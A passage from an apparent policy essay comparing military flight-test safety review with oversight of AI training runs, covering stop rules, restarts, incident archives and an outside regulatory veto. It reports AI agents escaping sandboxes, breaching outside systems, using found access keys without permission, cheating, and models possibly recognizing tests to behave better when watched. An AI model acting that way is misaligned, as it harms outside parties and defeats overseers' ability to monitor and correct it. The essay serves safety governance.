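| Corrective actions | Staff shall cut outside connections, preserve the model and records, trace any copies or data the agents produced, and notify affected organizations within 24 hours. |
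| Rating before controls | High |
| Rating after controls | High |
| Restart authority | The original approver or someone more senior, after the safety board has reviewed the cause. If the agents affected anyone outside the company, an outside assessor shall first verify the fix. |
| Comments | The rating covers all agents and all eight weeks. |

Most of the causes come from real incidents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models in the Hugging Face attack to cheat and to communicate with each other. The agent that reached the internet on September 20 did so through the training environment's address lookup service. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another case, in which a model trying to find some earnings figures looked for exposed access keys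 and used them without permission.

The five-minute rule is deliberately stricter than OpenAI's proposal, which would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. On September 20 someone acknowledged the alert promptly, but the run continued for hours. An acknowledgment shows only that someone has seen the alert, so the clock should keep running until someone records a reason to continue the run.

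The residual rating stays high because the run repeats the hazard so many times. Suppose the agents make 10 million attempts at tasks, and each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000 ≈ 1%

The chance of a break-in per attempt would have to be less than one in 10 billion to get below the Air Force's 0.1% line between levels C and D. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion attempts without a break-in, or 3,000 runs of this size.

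The calculation also wrongly treats the attempts as independent. Copies of one model share its flaws, and the model changes during training. If an agent breaks a rule, finishes its task and receives a reward, later agents become more likely to do the same. Entering a spin does not make an aircraft more likely to enter another. The limit on attempts is therefore the most important stop criterion, since it can end the run before training has strengthened the behavior.

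### Unexpected events and restarts

At the Air Force Test Center, only the approver or a more senior officer can restart a test suspended for safety. The closest thing to a restart rule for AI is a set of ten voluntary practices from three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they appeared on October 16, 2026. Under the practices, developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with. Before a restart, they should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk.

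These conditions are sensible, and the September failure shows why checking the shutdown mechanism matters. But the senior leaders could be the same people who want the run finished. At Edwards, the restart decision also belongs to an officer who is responsible for the mission, so flight testing does not fully solve this problem either.

A developer also has to decide what counts as an event. thezvi argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Flight testers would recognize the reasoning, because exceeding an aircraft's load limit is a warning even if nothing breaks. The number of incidents makes this difficult. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. If every minor oddity stopped a run, staff would soon look for reasons not to count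 oddities as events.

A workable rule would probably have two levels. An attempt to cross a security boundary or hide from a monitor would stop the run. Staff would log lesser surprises, such as an agent inventing a figure, and pause the run if these surprises occurred more often than predicted in the safety plan. The reviewers would have to set that rate before the run so that nobody could choose it to suit the results.

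### A shared archive

OpenAI has started publishing incident reports under a regular framework. ITPro reports that any employee can flag a case for disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. The October practices call for developers to share near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

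Unlike accident investigators, AI developers can rerun an incident with and without a proposed fix, provided they keep the model, its environment and an accurate record. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. An archive that allows such reruns could be much more useful than a collection of old hazard worksheets.

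An AI archive would still need an owner and a budget, which the flight test database lacked for years. Developers also have the usual reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached a health statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware. If the archive relied on companies to report promptly, it would probably receive many lessons late.

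### Where the analogy fails, and what survives

A test flight ends within hours, and reviewers can look at the data before the next one. A training run can last for months, and by the end the model may have capabilities the board never considered. An approval should therefore expire when the model passes an agreed capability level, even if the run is unfinished. OpenAI doubts that it can make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable. Flight testers rely on small steps because they can usually learn something about the next step from the last one, but this is less certain with an AI model.

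Staff can pause a training run and keep the model on disk while they decide what to do, whereas an aircraft in trouble still has to land. The X-31, for example, crashed on its way back after its last test point. But stopping a training run does not remove any copies the model has made or data it has already produced. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as IT之家 describes them, developers should make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. Without a record of those uses, a developer could stop the run and still train the next model on its data.

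The most awkward difference from flight testing is that an AI model, unlike a wing, may notice a test and behave better during it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, warned that models might recognize an alignment test, score well and then act differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. If so, a long series of clean results could be very weak evidence of safety. OpenAI wants developers to measure how often models recognize tests and to set levels that would block a run. This is sensible, but it works only if developers can detect when a model recognizes a test. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, Mediafax reports.

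The people at risk are different too. Test pilots know the danger and have some say in accepting it, though the Marines in the back of the V-22 at Marana had much less. Hugging Face staff and Australians who use public health services did not agree to take part in an OpenAI experiment. A company executive can accept a risk to the company's money or computers, but it is hard to see how an executive could accept a risk to a stranger's data. Flight testing handles danger to the public separately, through range safety, and AI review should do the same.

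Despite these differences, the parts of flight test review that deal with people rather than aircraft also apply to AI. A research leader with a deadline tends to read an ambiguous result favorably, just as a flight test manager does, so someone else should set the risk level. A junior engineer who doubts a decision needs a way to make sure the approver sees the objection. People who have just stopped a run will want to restart it, so they should agree in advance on the conditions for restarting. The confusion over who should stop OpenAI's run in September was much like the X-31 team's failure to put its information together.

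In his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson urges people to look beyond specific rules and laws to company culture. He is right that determined managers can satisfy a checklist while ignoring its purpose. But an outsider can find a missing signature or an unanswered objection much more easily than they can inspect a company's culture.

### The case for a veto outside the company

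The strongest reason for an outside veto is that outsiders bear much of the risk. A developer earns the revenue from a faster run, while another organization may suffer the break-in. Competition also weakens voluntary promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

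Military aviation offers a precedent for outside oversight. After Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft in Afghanistan, Sir Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended an independent regulator for defence aviation. Harbottle, a former army helicopter pilot, recalls in *Building safety and risk* that safety had been "pretty much a paper-work exercise". Haddon-Cave also called for better safety cases, so he evidently did not think an outside regulator could make up for a poor analysis.

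US proposals for such a veto differ in what the government could block and when:

- **Senate negotiators, September 2026.** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws.
- **Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026.** The government could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to revise it.
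- **Amodei's outline, November 30, 2026.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models. The law would allow a block on training as well as release if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

The October draft was the weakest of these as a counterpart to flight test review, because once a catastrophe is imminent, an official may have no more time to act than the X-31's test conductor had. Under Amodei's later outline, reviewers would examine the risk before training, which is much closer to a safety board's work.

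Some politicians think even this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Flight test review can't settle this disagreement, because reviewers assume that somebody wants to fly the aircraft eventually and look for ways to do it with less risk.

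Companies have a fair point that few outsiders understand the newest models, but there are also very few companies to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A government could hire a few dozen specialists to oversee five companies, though it would have to at least approach the companies' salaries. AI Central objects that audits and duties of care would not fix weak isolation or other engineering faults. That objection holds for auditors who only read policies, but less so for those who can test the isolation.

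Secrecy complicates outside review but doesn't rule it out. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own evidence, and it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. thezvi thinks this falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Still, the arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders examine unreleased models without publishing its secrets. An outside body with a veto could work under similar terms.

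The objection about speed is correct for live stops. No regulator could reliably understand an alert and order a halt within five minutes, so that job has to stay with automatic limits and the staff on duty. Approvals and restarts can wait, because a frozen model does no harm while people debate what to do with it. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones, which would give an outside reviewer ample time. Anthropic has chosen 14 days for its own models. InfoCom describes this as a planned trial, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the rule already applies, with an exemption for safety work.

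The regulator could also fail. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep competitors out. Officials should therefore have to give written reasons and decide by a deadline, and companies should be able to appeal their decisions. Limiting the veto to the most capable models would spare small companies most of the cost.

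Whoever holds a veto also needs a clear limit to enforce, and general measures of AI capability do not yet provide a good one. OpenAI proposes to base shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A range safety officer knows the boundary and the vehicle's position, but an AI regulator using perplexity might not be sure where the limit is or where a model stands relative to it.

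Restarts after a breach are a better place to begin. Whether an agent entered someone else's system is usually a question of fact, and an assessor can test whether the company has closed the route. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research still had not verified OpenAI's fixes to the weaknesses they had found. If OpenAI had needed their agreement to resume training, its 11-day pause would have lasted at least 32 days. Such a delay is substantial in a close race, so the same rule would have to bind OpenAI's competitors.
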